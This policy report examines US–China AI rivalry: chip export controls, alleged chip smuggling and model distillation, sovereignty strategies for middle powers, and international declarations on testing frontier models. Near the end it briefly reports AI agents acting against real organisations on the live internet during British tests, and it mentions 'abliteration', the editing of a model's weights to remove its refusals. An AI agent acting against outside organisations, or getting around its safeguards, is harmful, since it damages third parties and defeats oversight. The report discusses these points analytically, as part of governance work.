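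Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in particular about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that American officials are investigating for diverting chips to China. Huang said he learned of the investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The senators also questioned Huang about an undisclosed relationship with one of its former executives (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

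Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it embarrassed his company, but he gave no figure for its scale. Johnson cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion. If a fifth of those chips had reached China, they would have matched Nvidia's licensed sales there for a whole quarter. Nobody has published evidence of the actual share. More may come out soon, because *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

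### The distillation accusations

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The six were Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory listed the models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to the Associated Press (2026).

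American companies had made similar accusations since early in the year. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of systematically copying American models. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. But Kratsios defended "legitimate AI distillation", which companies everywhere use to make smaller and cheaper models, and objected only to large-scale covert copying (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)).

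Distillation is not itself illegal. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. A company that ignores these terms may be in breach of contract, which is a civil matter. An intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had preferred lobbying to suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

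The US government could also punish the companies by cutting them off from American suppliers. TechRadar reported that the White House considered blacklisting DeepSeek over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, but held back to avoid raising tensions. Blacklisting would not have stopped DeepSeek from buying access to American models through a reseller, so American AI companies' checks on their customers would still matter.

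China rejected the agencies' accusations, and its officials have defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. Kratsios's own statement shows that it is, but customers do not normally need to disguise their requests to use it.

### How much distillation explains

In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), an American official says Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagree, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their own version, since American officials want stricter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their work.

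Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents show that distillation is common in Chinese industry but not how much it contributed to the best models. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and produced 10,750 examples, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If each example were 2,000 tokens long, the set would have been about 20 million tokens. Qwen2.5 had already been trained on 18 trillion, nearly a million times as many.

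Distilled examples can matter even when they make up a small share of the training data, because a few good ones late in training can teach a model to reason through a problem or use a tool. This works only if the model has already learned a great deal, so distillation can explain much of a Chinese model's skill at particular tasks but not how its developer built the underlying model.

Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than four weeks in total when the White House accused Moonshot of copying it. In that time, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to refine a model, but hardly to build a large one from scratch.

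A better test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models and compare the two. Chinese developers could do this, but they have little reason to publish the results. American companies could try it with an open Chinese model, although they would have to guess what data its developer used.

### Published research

Research is the hardest of the three to restrict. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and anyone can still read the paper. American export rules generally exempt published information and basic research. A government could reduce funding for open research or press companies to keep new methods secret. The leading American companies already reveal much less than they used to. But secrecy also slows American universities and start-ups.

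The United States would also lose something if both countries stopped publishing. In 2024, DeepSeek described a method of reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources, and American researchers soon adopted it. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reported that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open-weight models.

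### China's own policy on advanced models

China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China and have no compute threshold. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment and must be registered with the authorities. These checks can therefore apply to a model trained with little compute if millions of people use it, but not to a far more powerful one used only inside a laboratory. A voluntary framework from September 2025 comes closer to singling out advanced models, because it grades risk by how intelligent a system is as well as by where and how widely it is used.

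*AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported in July that China, like the United States, was tightening control over frontier models. Governments increasingly wanted to decide when developers could release these models, who could use them and which abilities to restrict. For China, that would go beyond its earlier concern with what chatbots tell the public.

In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese policymakers and the Chinese AI industry care more than their American counterparts about efficient models, wide use, and AI in machines such as robots. Limited access to computing power and capital is one reason. Distillation suits these aims because it produces small models that are cheap enough for a factory to run. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage the technique for this purpose but do not tell companies to distil American models.

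Publishing the weights of good models also gives China influence abroad. A Brazilian start-up that builds on Qwen has a reason to learn Alibaba's tools and perhaps to rent its servers later. After the June export order, Chinese developers could point out that nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public. Their models also carry some Chinese political limits, since the 2023 rules require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". A user with the weights can train many of these limits away.

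The influence China gains from publishing its models is weaker than Washington's influence over Anthropic's customers. China cannot cut off a foreign ministry that runs its own copy of a Chinese model, and it earns nothing from the copy. Restricting the strongest models at home would also conflict with publishing them. If Beijing decided that a model was too good at hacking for general release, its developer would have to keep the weights private, and China would lose some of the goodwill it gets from openness.

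### Whether restrictions preserve a lead

Restrictions help the United States if the benefit of delaying Chinese developers outweighs both the cost to American companies and the boost to China's own chip industry.

A chip shortage could delay Chinese companies substantially. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, Nvidia's licensed sales in one quarter would come to about 80,000 chips. Running together at 40% of peak speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks. The chips went to several customers, but a single quarter's sales can add that much computing power. Chips also limit how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve, so a shortage would slow Chinese companies even if their best model kept up.

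Chinese models have stayed only some months behind American ones despite four years of export controls. The controls have therefore not produced a long lead, though they may still have helped, because the gap might have closed without them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that American officials repeatedly underestimated the ways around the controls. For instance, developers could make up for weaker chips by using very large numbers of them, though inefficiently.

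The lost sales are small so far. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter, which Xinhua reported as $115.8 billion, and the tariff on it would have been about $600 million. When demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the chips that Chinese customers cannot have to someone else, so the real loss is smaller still. Huang's objection is about the longer term, and he said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". If Chinese programmers learn to write for Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, Huawei gets the customers and experience it needs to improve, and may later compete with Nvidia in other countries.

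The most serious drawback of American chip export controls is that they encourage China to become self-sufficient, although selling it more chips might not prevent this. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond what the controls were meant to allow. But China wants its own chips whether or not it can buy American ones. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for them. The controls strengthen the push for self-sufficiency by giving Chinese companies a commercial reason to buy domestic chips that they would otherwise reject.

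How to weigh these effects depends on when a lead matters most. Suppose strict controls keep Chinese developers an extra six months behind until 2030, but also lead China to make equally good chips in 2032 instead of 2035. That trade is worth accepting if AI will transform research and warfare before 2030, but China's three-year gain in chipmaking matters more if the benefits of AI come from decades of wide use, as Jeffrey Ding argues.

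In either case, the American policy of 2026 was a poor compromise. The sales allowed in January eased China's shortage of chips, while the constant threat of a cut-off gave Chinese companies a strong reason to look for domestic suppliers. Consistently allowing sales or consistently blocking them would have had only one of these disadvantages.

Restrictions on distillation have smaller drawbacks, since they cost American companies little revenue and don't help Huawei sell chips. But they are hard to enforce. A developer of a popular model has to pick out a copier's requests from millions of ordinary ones, and stricter identity checks inconvenience honest customers. Even imperfect checks can slow a copier down and raise its costs. Kratsios argued in April that better detection would make it risky for foreign companies to depend on distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale"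 campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Talks between the two governments

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The commitment required little of either country, since neither had proposed to hand over those decisions, and neither can easily check that the other is keeping it.

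Under President Trump, the talks have been more about trade. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. Reuters described the resulting licensing arrangement as negotiated by the two governments. The arrangement gave China chips and the United States tariff revenue, but its future became doubtful after Nvidia stopped shipping.

In July 2026, Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official who spoke to Reuters. The dispute was still causing friction before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, where Trump and Xi were expected to meet. Washington announced its new chip rule days before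 the summit.

A promise to act against theft would mean little until the two governments agreed on what counts as theft. Washington could count as theft any large campaign that uses false accounts to violate a company's terms of service, while Beijing could treat the same campaign as a contract dispute between a supplier and its customers.

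## What countries without frontier developers can do

Most countries have no frontier AI developer, and many of their governments have responded with plans for "AI sovereignty". Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* describes sovereign AI strategies as ways for a country to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests. Politicians use the term "sovereignty" for at least four different things, with very different costs.

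| Meaning | Example | Protects against | Does not protect against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning a model | South Korea's national model project | A foreign company withdrawing the model | Falling behind, or losing the supply of chips |
| Hosting a model at home | Germany's planned OpenAI service, run by an SAP subsidiary | Data leaving the country | The developer or its government ending the service |
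| Being able to switch supplier | A tax office that has tested its software with two models | One supplier's withdrawal or price rise | An order that covers every supplier it uses |
| Having leverage over suppliers | Dutch machines for making chips | A foreign government that would lose more than it gained | A government willing to bear the loss |

No middle power can be completely independent in AI. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, quotes a colleague's finding that such independence is "structurally infeasible for almost any country", because AI depends on minerals, energy, chips, networks and data, and a few countries control key parts of each. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* adds that countries without the best systems will depend on those that have them. This is a fair warning, but a country that uses the best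 foreign systems also depends on their supplier. Governments therefore have to choose between kinds of dependence, and the best choice depends on how AI develops.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, sort possible futures by how fast frontier models improve and by the size of the frontier premium, the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives.

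| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | What would help a middle power most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Controlling something the United States needs |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Quickly reorganising firms and public services around AI |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Securing a high tier through alliances and contracts |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Using cheap models more widely than competitors do |

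The advice for Chokepoint World comes from Carnegie, while the other three entries are inferences from the two variables. In Chokepoint World, a few companies use huge amounts of computing power to pull ahead and find ways to stop others from distilling their models. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and its security agencies limit who can use the strongest systems. A middle power then needs a place in the supply chain, or some other mutual dependence, that makes the United States reluctant to cut it off.

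In late 2026, a tax office is close to the Transform or Die scenario, because progress is fast and open models trail the frontier by only a few months on general tasks. A national cyber agency is closer to Chokepoint World, because the best hacking models are available only to approved users. One country may therefore need two strategies for different kinds of work. The Carnegie article also warns that the variables are linked, since spending more on computing could speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage.

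Even if models are close in capability, only a few companies may sell them. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures by whether models become interchangeable and by how much capital a developer needs. In its "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only companies the size of Exxon can afford to produce them. A country could then switch suppliers easily but could not become a supplier itself.

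### A national model

If a country trains its own model, no foreign company can withdraw it. The country also gains people who know how to train, repair and evaluate models, which is useful even if its own model is mediocre.

South Korea's government announced about 530 billion won (roughly $390 million) in 2025 for Korean companies competing to build AI models. Epoch AI's list of notable models had 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight Korean in 2025, and Brookings reports that Epoch AI has added four Korean models from the first half of 2026. This is a good return on a small budget, although Brookings acknowledges that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones.

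Japan's Noetra project, whose 44 investors include MUFG Bank, has the narrower aim of developing models for robots and other machines, using data from Japanese factories. The factories can keep that data private through federated training, in which each trains a copy of the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. At an assumed price of $50,000 each, these would cost about $1.4 billion, before buildings and electricity. The United States could block further deliveries, but it could not easily stop chips already running in Japan.

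The main objection to a national chatbot is that it has to compete with Chinese open-weight models that are nearly free. If it is worse, officials will avoid it unless the government makes them use it, and then public services suffer. Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a responsible middle power should not give up access to the frontier, because some important uses, though not necessarily every task, are likely enough to need the best AI. Noetra avoids much of this problem because American companies are less dominant in factories, although China already has about 4.5 times as many industrial robots as Japan. Noetra is also slow, with its first major model expected around fiscal year 2028 and one designed for robots around 2030.

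### A pooled multinational model

Several countries together could afford much more than one alone. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills, could build frontier models. By its estimate, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity. A jointly owned frontier model would let these countries avoid the two alternatives described in the Oxford Martin School's summary: dependence if they rely on foreign models, and weakness if they limit their use of them.

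A rough calculation supports the claim that one such model is affordable. A cluster of 100,000 H200 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, could perform the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, in about five months. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion. But if leading developers' compute kept doubling every six months, matching their training runs in December 2026 would take about seven times as many chips, costing $21 billion, and the partners would have to keep paying for larger runs after that.

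Europe's planned spending on AI "gigafactories", very large shared computing centres, is small compared with what the largest American technology companies invest. In February 2025 the European Union said it aimed to raise €20 billion for them. The tender that opened in July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven sites, and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from investors. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on all their equipment and buildings in 2026. The first gigafactories should open around mid-2028 and will provide computing power rather than a finished model.

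Brookings therefore proposes a more modest form of cooperation called "modular sovereignty". Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and testing, while each country and its companies kept control of their own applications. They would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and other systems where buyers care about who controls the technology as well as its price. Countries that contributed money, data or orders would get corresponding rights to use the results. Major spending would require a supermajority, so no single member could block it.

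Even this would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, Brookings estimates, while existing European and national funds could plausibly supply only tens of billions. Brookings hopes public purchasing can help fill the gap. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1% of that to shared AI projects would create €20 billion of annual orders, which companies could borrow against. However, a hospital that has to buy from the coalition may pay more or get a worse product.

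The record of European joint projects is mixed. Airbus became a world-class aircraft maker because one company was responsible for the planes and airlines placed binding orders. Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud, had an association that wrote standards, but it had little capital and nobody had to deliver a product. A pooled AI project would have to resemble Airbus, so governments would have to agree on who hosts it and who gets the jobs. Taylor and Tan (2025) advise starting with problems where good data and technology already exist and voters can easily see the benefits. This favours a joint project on power grids, for example, over a race to build the world's best general model.

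Washington might also object to a project by allies. Brookings lists possible responses, including conditions on chip licences and pressure through security relationships. It also points out that the draft American letter of August warned against "duplicative initiatives" without naming China, so officials could use the same wording against allies. A separate Carnegie Endowment paper recommends a coalition that includes the United States. That would make retaliation less likely but leave the other members dependent on American decisions.

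Leicht sees promise in a pooled frontier project but thinks it probably won't happen, according to Reed, who interviewed him in June 2026. The financing and timetable support his doubt. Joint purchasing is more realistic because governments can start with a few partners and existing models.

### Faster adoption

A cheaper strategy is to let others pay to develop frontier AI and concentrate on using it well. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete or even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This applies Jeffrey Ding's argument about wide use to countries that could not lead in invention. Forethought, a research organisation, adds that most of the things that make AI valuable, such as workers, factories and customers, are outside the United States, so much of the economic gain should also go to other countries, provided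 they keep their access to AI.

Estonia began giving about 20,000 secondary-school pupils access to AI tools in September 2025, initially through an arrangement with OpenAI. At an assumed €10 per pupil per month, a ten-month school year would cost €2 million, plus the cost of training teachers. Training a frontier model would cost thousands of times as much. The benefits are less certain, because pupils who can use the tools to understand an essay topic can also use them to avoid writing the essay. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* favours narrower uses, such as automating farm work or making shipyards more productive, where a firm can measure the result.

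Adopting foreign AI can make a country more dependent on its suppliers. Brookings warns that as foreign systems move into factories and public services, data accumulates inside them and workers learn skills that apply to only one product, which makes switching expensive. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to a related argument, that Europe should pay almost any price for access, including special energy and permitting terms for large American cloud companies. Caffarra is right that the price matters, since a country loses money if it pays €2 billion a year in subsidies to secure a better model that saves its firms €1 billion a year.

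Forethought argues that wide adoption also protects a country, because a company loses more revenue if it cuts off a large customer. That gives the company a reason to resist an order like the one in June, but the American government made that decision despite Anthropic's foreign sales. A country can protect itself better by designing each system so that it can also run on a second supplier's model, and by testing the switch regularly. This adds some cost at the start but does not require the country to wait for its own model.

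### Reliance on open-weight models

The second model can be one with published weights. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) reports that three providers account for about 88% of the AI that American companies use through APIs in working products. It compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. Its author works for Reflection, which develops open models and would profit from a switch to them, but the comparison is basically sound because no supplier can withdraw a copy that a government runs itself.

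AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built a version of its Sea-Lion model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen in 2025. Alibaba had already done the pre-training, the most expensive step, so the programme did not have to repeat it. Singapore had set aside S$70 million (about US$52 million) for the wider language-model effort, which also paid for research and training.

Open models still leave a country dependent on foreign developers, who may stop publishing new versions. A government can reduce this risk by using open models from several countries. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a more ambitious option, a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware that would compete with the American and Chinese systems. This would work only if middle powers agreed on purchasing standards and bought together.

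Open models are better insurance for office work than for cyber defence. An older model is often good enough for office work, but in cyber defence attackers can download the same model the defenders use.

### Control of a supply-chain chokepoint

American AI companies depend on other countries too. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* lists Taiwan for chip manufacturing, South Korea for high-bandwidth memory, Japan for specialty chemicals and the Netherlands for lithography, the process of printing circuits onto silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The company took decades to develop them and spends more than €4 billion a year on research.

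Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy think this kind of leverage would be valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in the most dangerous ones. China showed in 2025 that such leverage can work. After Beijing tightened its controls on rare earths, metals used in motors and electronics, the United States suspended a new export-control rule for a year as part of a trade truce. But China is a great power with many ways to retaliate, so its success is weaker evidence of what the Netherlands could achieve.

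Withholding ASML's machines would be a poor response to a brief cut-off of AI access. Existing machines stay in use for years, so chip production would not fall for many months. The first customers to suffer would include TSMC in Taiwan, which would have had no part in the cut-off. ASML could reduce production sooner by refusing to service machines, but it would lose revenue and its customers' trust. The United States could also retaliate, because the machines contain American parts and its export rules cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Withholding South Korea's memory chips would have a faster effect, since data-centre builders constantly need new ones, but South Korea relies on American troops for its defence.

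Carnegie and Brookings disagree about how openly countries should use this power. Carnegie wants them to seek leverage that would make Washington hesitate to cut off their access, while Brookings warns that using supplies to apply pressure would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. A government can follow both recommendations by making sure Washington understands the mutual dependence without threatening to exploit it. That might discourage Washington from cutting off access, but it could not reliably restore access once lost.

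Countries can also trade what they have for access. Chatham House recommends concentrating on one or two specialities, blocking foreign takeovers of important companies, and negotiating long-term access in exchange for specialised capabilities. Forethought suggests hosting data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access. This is most promising for countries with plentiful energy, such as the Gulf states or Canada, because electricity could be the main limit on AI by 2030, according to Chatham House. But a company's guarantee does not override an American export order, so a country would also need a commitment from the US government or a copy of the model that works offline.

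Most countries have no chokepoint and could not create one quickly. Taiwan invested in chips in the early 1980s, long before anyone knew they would be essential to AI. As a fallback, Leicht suggests that each country invest in what would stay scarce if intelligence became abundant. Leicht accepts that this is imperfect, because the United States would still have more leverage and a reason to develop its own supplies.

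### A three-week cut-off

In a hypothetical mid-sized country, 100,000 public employees use the best American model, and each saves two hours of work a week. If a US government order cuts off that model for three weeks and the country has no substitute, it loses the 600,000 hours of work the model would have saved.

Suppose that a government's national model is half as useful as a frontier model, an open model is three-quarters as useful, and a pooled model would be 90% as useful once built. Under the adoption strategy, the government has doubled the number of users to 200,000 but has no substitute for the frontier model.

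| Strategy | Saved hours lost in three weeks | What the cyber agency still has |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 600,000 | Older tools |
| National model, already running | 300,000 | A weaker model |
| Pooled model, finished | 60,000 | A model close to the frontier |
| Pooled model, still being built | 600,000 | Older tools |
| Faster adoption, no substitute | 1,200,000 | Older tools, and more systems to protect |
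| Open-weight model, already installed | 150,000 | A model some months behind, which attackers also have |
| Open-weight model, installed after a week | 300,000 | The same model, a week late |
| Supply-chain leverage, if it fails to prevent the order | 600,000 | Older tools |

Faster adoption may be the best choice over a year, even though it looks worst in this table. In the other 49 weeks, the larger group of users saves 19.6 million hours, compared with 9.8 million for the smaller one, and its additional loss is only 600,000 hours. The two strategies work well together, because an installed open model would reduce the larger group's total loss from 1.2 million hours to 300,000.

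The cyber agency is an exception, because if attackers discover a flaw in the hospital system during those three weeks, the damage may exceed a year of savings. The country would therefore have good reason to spend more on keeping frontier access for a few security teams than for all its other staff.

The cheapest precaution, which the table omits, is to test an alternative model in advance. During the real order in June, customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products. A country that had already tested one of these alternatives could have switched within hours. It would have needed an open or national model only if the order had covered every American supplier.

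### Poorer countries

For many poorer countries, losing the best model for three weeks would hardly matter because few people there can afford it. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is 40% of an average income of $600. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet. Leicht and Ball also distinguish middle powers from the least developed countries by their institutions, since AI can improve a tax office only if the office already works.

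Price often matters more to these countries than being at the frontier. Suppose a rural clinic asks a model 200 questions a day, using 2,000 tokens for each question and answer. At $10 per million tokens, the clinic would pay about $1,460 a year, but an open model at $0.50 per million would cost $73. If the cheaper model answers nearly as well in the local language, the clinic can spend the difference on medicine.

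Hosting the model within the country can cost much more than using it remotely. A server with eight chips at $30,000 each costs $240,000. If it draws 10 kilowatts all year, its electricity costs about $17,500 at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, and frequent power cuts would add the cost of a generator. Hundreds of clinics sharing the server could afford this, but a single clinic could not. Small models that run on a phone or laptop need neither a server nor a constant connection, though they make more mistakes.

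Ereli (2026) argues in *The Compute Hierarchy* that AI inequality is now about who can produce the technology, not who can use it. This describes Brazil or Turkey better than it describes a country where most schools have no electricity. In such a country, access is still a problem, and spending on power lines and teachers may do more good than spending on a national computing centre.

Donors pay for some of the first projects. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million in funding and technical support to bring AI to 1,000 primary-care clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is about $50,000 per clinic, enough for equipment and training as well as a model. The clinics could lose the service when the funding ends, even if no government restricts access. A health ministry can reduce that risk by choosing software that also works with a cheaper open model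 and by training local staff to maintain the software.

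## Joint government calls for shared rules on frontier models

In autumn 2026, governments that cannot build frontier models jointly called for rules on how companies test them and report accidents. In British tests that July, agents had acted against real organisations on the live internet. Such an agent can reach a hospital in Nairobi as easily as one in London, so a country can be harmed by a frontier model it has never used, even if it has secured its own access to AI.

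### Why access is not enough

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a treaty proposal, argues that governments may be unable to protect their citizens from AI misuse or loss of control unless they cooperate. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, made the same case to the Security Council on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

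Most governments also lack information. Bengio's panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, leaving about 10% for all other countries. Dangerous AI abilities will therefore probably appear first in those two countries, and other governments may learn of them only when a company publishes its results or an attack succeeds. Uppsala University (2026) points out that a state that relies on foreign systems also gives up control over how developers build those systems and what values the systems contain.

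Many governments nevertheless put other needs first. Consultations before a UN meeting on AI in Geneva in July drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Governments were the only group to rank building skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups chose safety.

### The Call for Control

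Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September. Its 22 signatories are the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, so another may have joined.

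The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

The leaders want testing before deployment to be "mandatory", but they ask this of companies, which cannot impose a legal duty on themselves. Eight of the 20 countries already have such a duty in law because they belong to the European Union, whose AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them. A similar law in Moldova would have less effect, because a company could stop selling there at little cost. A requirement to test before deployment would also let a company use a powerful, untested model internally for months before it releases anything.

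The leaders say qualified evaluators should get "sufficient access to assess risks", but they do not define sufficient access. It could mean several weeks with an unrestricted model or three days with an ordinary account. They also want countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation. A Kenyan ministry, for example, could then rely on another country's test report instead of paying for its own institute.

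Shared incident reporting would fill a gap in existing laws. A developer that discovers a critical incident on 1 March has to tell California by 16 March, but a Singaporean bank that uses the same model may not be told. Governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. If one regulator counts every attempted break-in and another counts only successful ones, nobody can combine their figures. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents.

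The leaders are most cautious about a new international institution. They ask UN members to "explore creating" one that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They do not propose giving it the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, governments and companies signed a longer text together. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

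Other official copies differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) leaves out Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society signatories. It also omits "verification" from the urgent priorities, which both the Dutch copy and the French president's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include.

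Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had signed both the Call and the Declaration. The American and Chinese governments signed neither, although both had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) noted that Google and Meta were also missing from the Paris signatories. Google's absence matters more for an agreement on frontier models because it is one of the three companies with the strongest public models.

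In broad terms, the signatories commit to creating a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They accept responsibility according to their role in developing, supplying or regulating AI, and agree to share information about incidents and set up early warnings. The details range from fairly firm promises to statements that a measure would be useful.

| Subject | Who | Wording | What it leaves open |
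|---|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Everyone | "committed to establishing" | The deadline |
| Publishing evaluation findings | Everyone | "agree to publish" | Who decides which findings are too sensitive |
| Following national safety standards | Everyone | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | What happens in countries without such standards |
| Disclosing abilities and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Who receives the information, and when |
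| Independent evaluation | Developers | Support it "where appropriate" | Who decides when it is appropriate |
| Ability to shut down models | Developers | "commit to implement" | Copies outside the developer's control |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Policy makers | "recognize the need" for clarity | Who pays |
| Common incident classification | Everyone | "recognize the value" | Whether anyone has to report |
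| Safe channels for whistleblowers | Policy makers | "commit to offer" | Which office runs them |

None of these clauses creates a legal duty. The Dutch government calls the document a "diplomatic statement". It contains no penalties and does not assign anyone to check compliance. Developers must comply with existing laws, such as the AI Act in Europe, whether or not they signed.

The promise on shutting models down goes further than the Call because it covers training and internal use. The promise on independent evaluation is much weaker, since developers need only support it in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could therefore sign and still let American agencies test its models before Britain's AISI does, which caused a dispute in September.

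The Declaration also covers "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Developers acknowledge the risk and the importance of addressing it while keeping the benefits of open models, but they do not commit to a specific remedy. This is understandable, because nobody has a reliable way to stop someone from editing a downloaded model.

### The International Network

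The Declaration gives a supporting role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies. The Network grew out of a network of AI safety institutes that leaders agreed to create at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, the institutes would monitor incidents and share information about models' abilities and risks. The Paris signatories hope the Network can make test results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

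Test results from different institutes are hard to compare when their methods differ. Suppose a model has an independent 20% chance of breaking into a test system on each attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will report a success rate of about 20%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89%, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Both figures are correct, but a minister who reads only the figures might think the institutes tested different models.

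The Network can agree on such rules without seeing any unreleased model. Its members can also write shared tests, translate them and train evaluators in countries that have few. They can test released models as ordinary customers and examine open-weight models more thoroughly, with the safeguards removed. Such examination is useful for Chinese open-weight models, which the American review framework reportedly excludes.

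Without early access, though, the Network cannot warn anyone before a release, and it cannot test a restricted model such as Mythos at all. Even a member with early access may be unable to share what it learns if its agreement with the developer requires confidentiality.

### The UK–Norway statement

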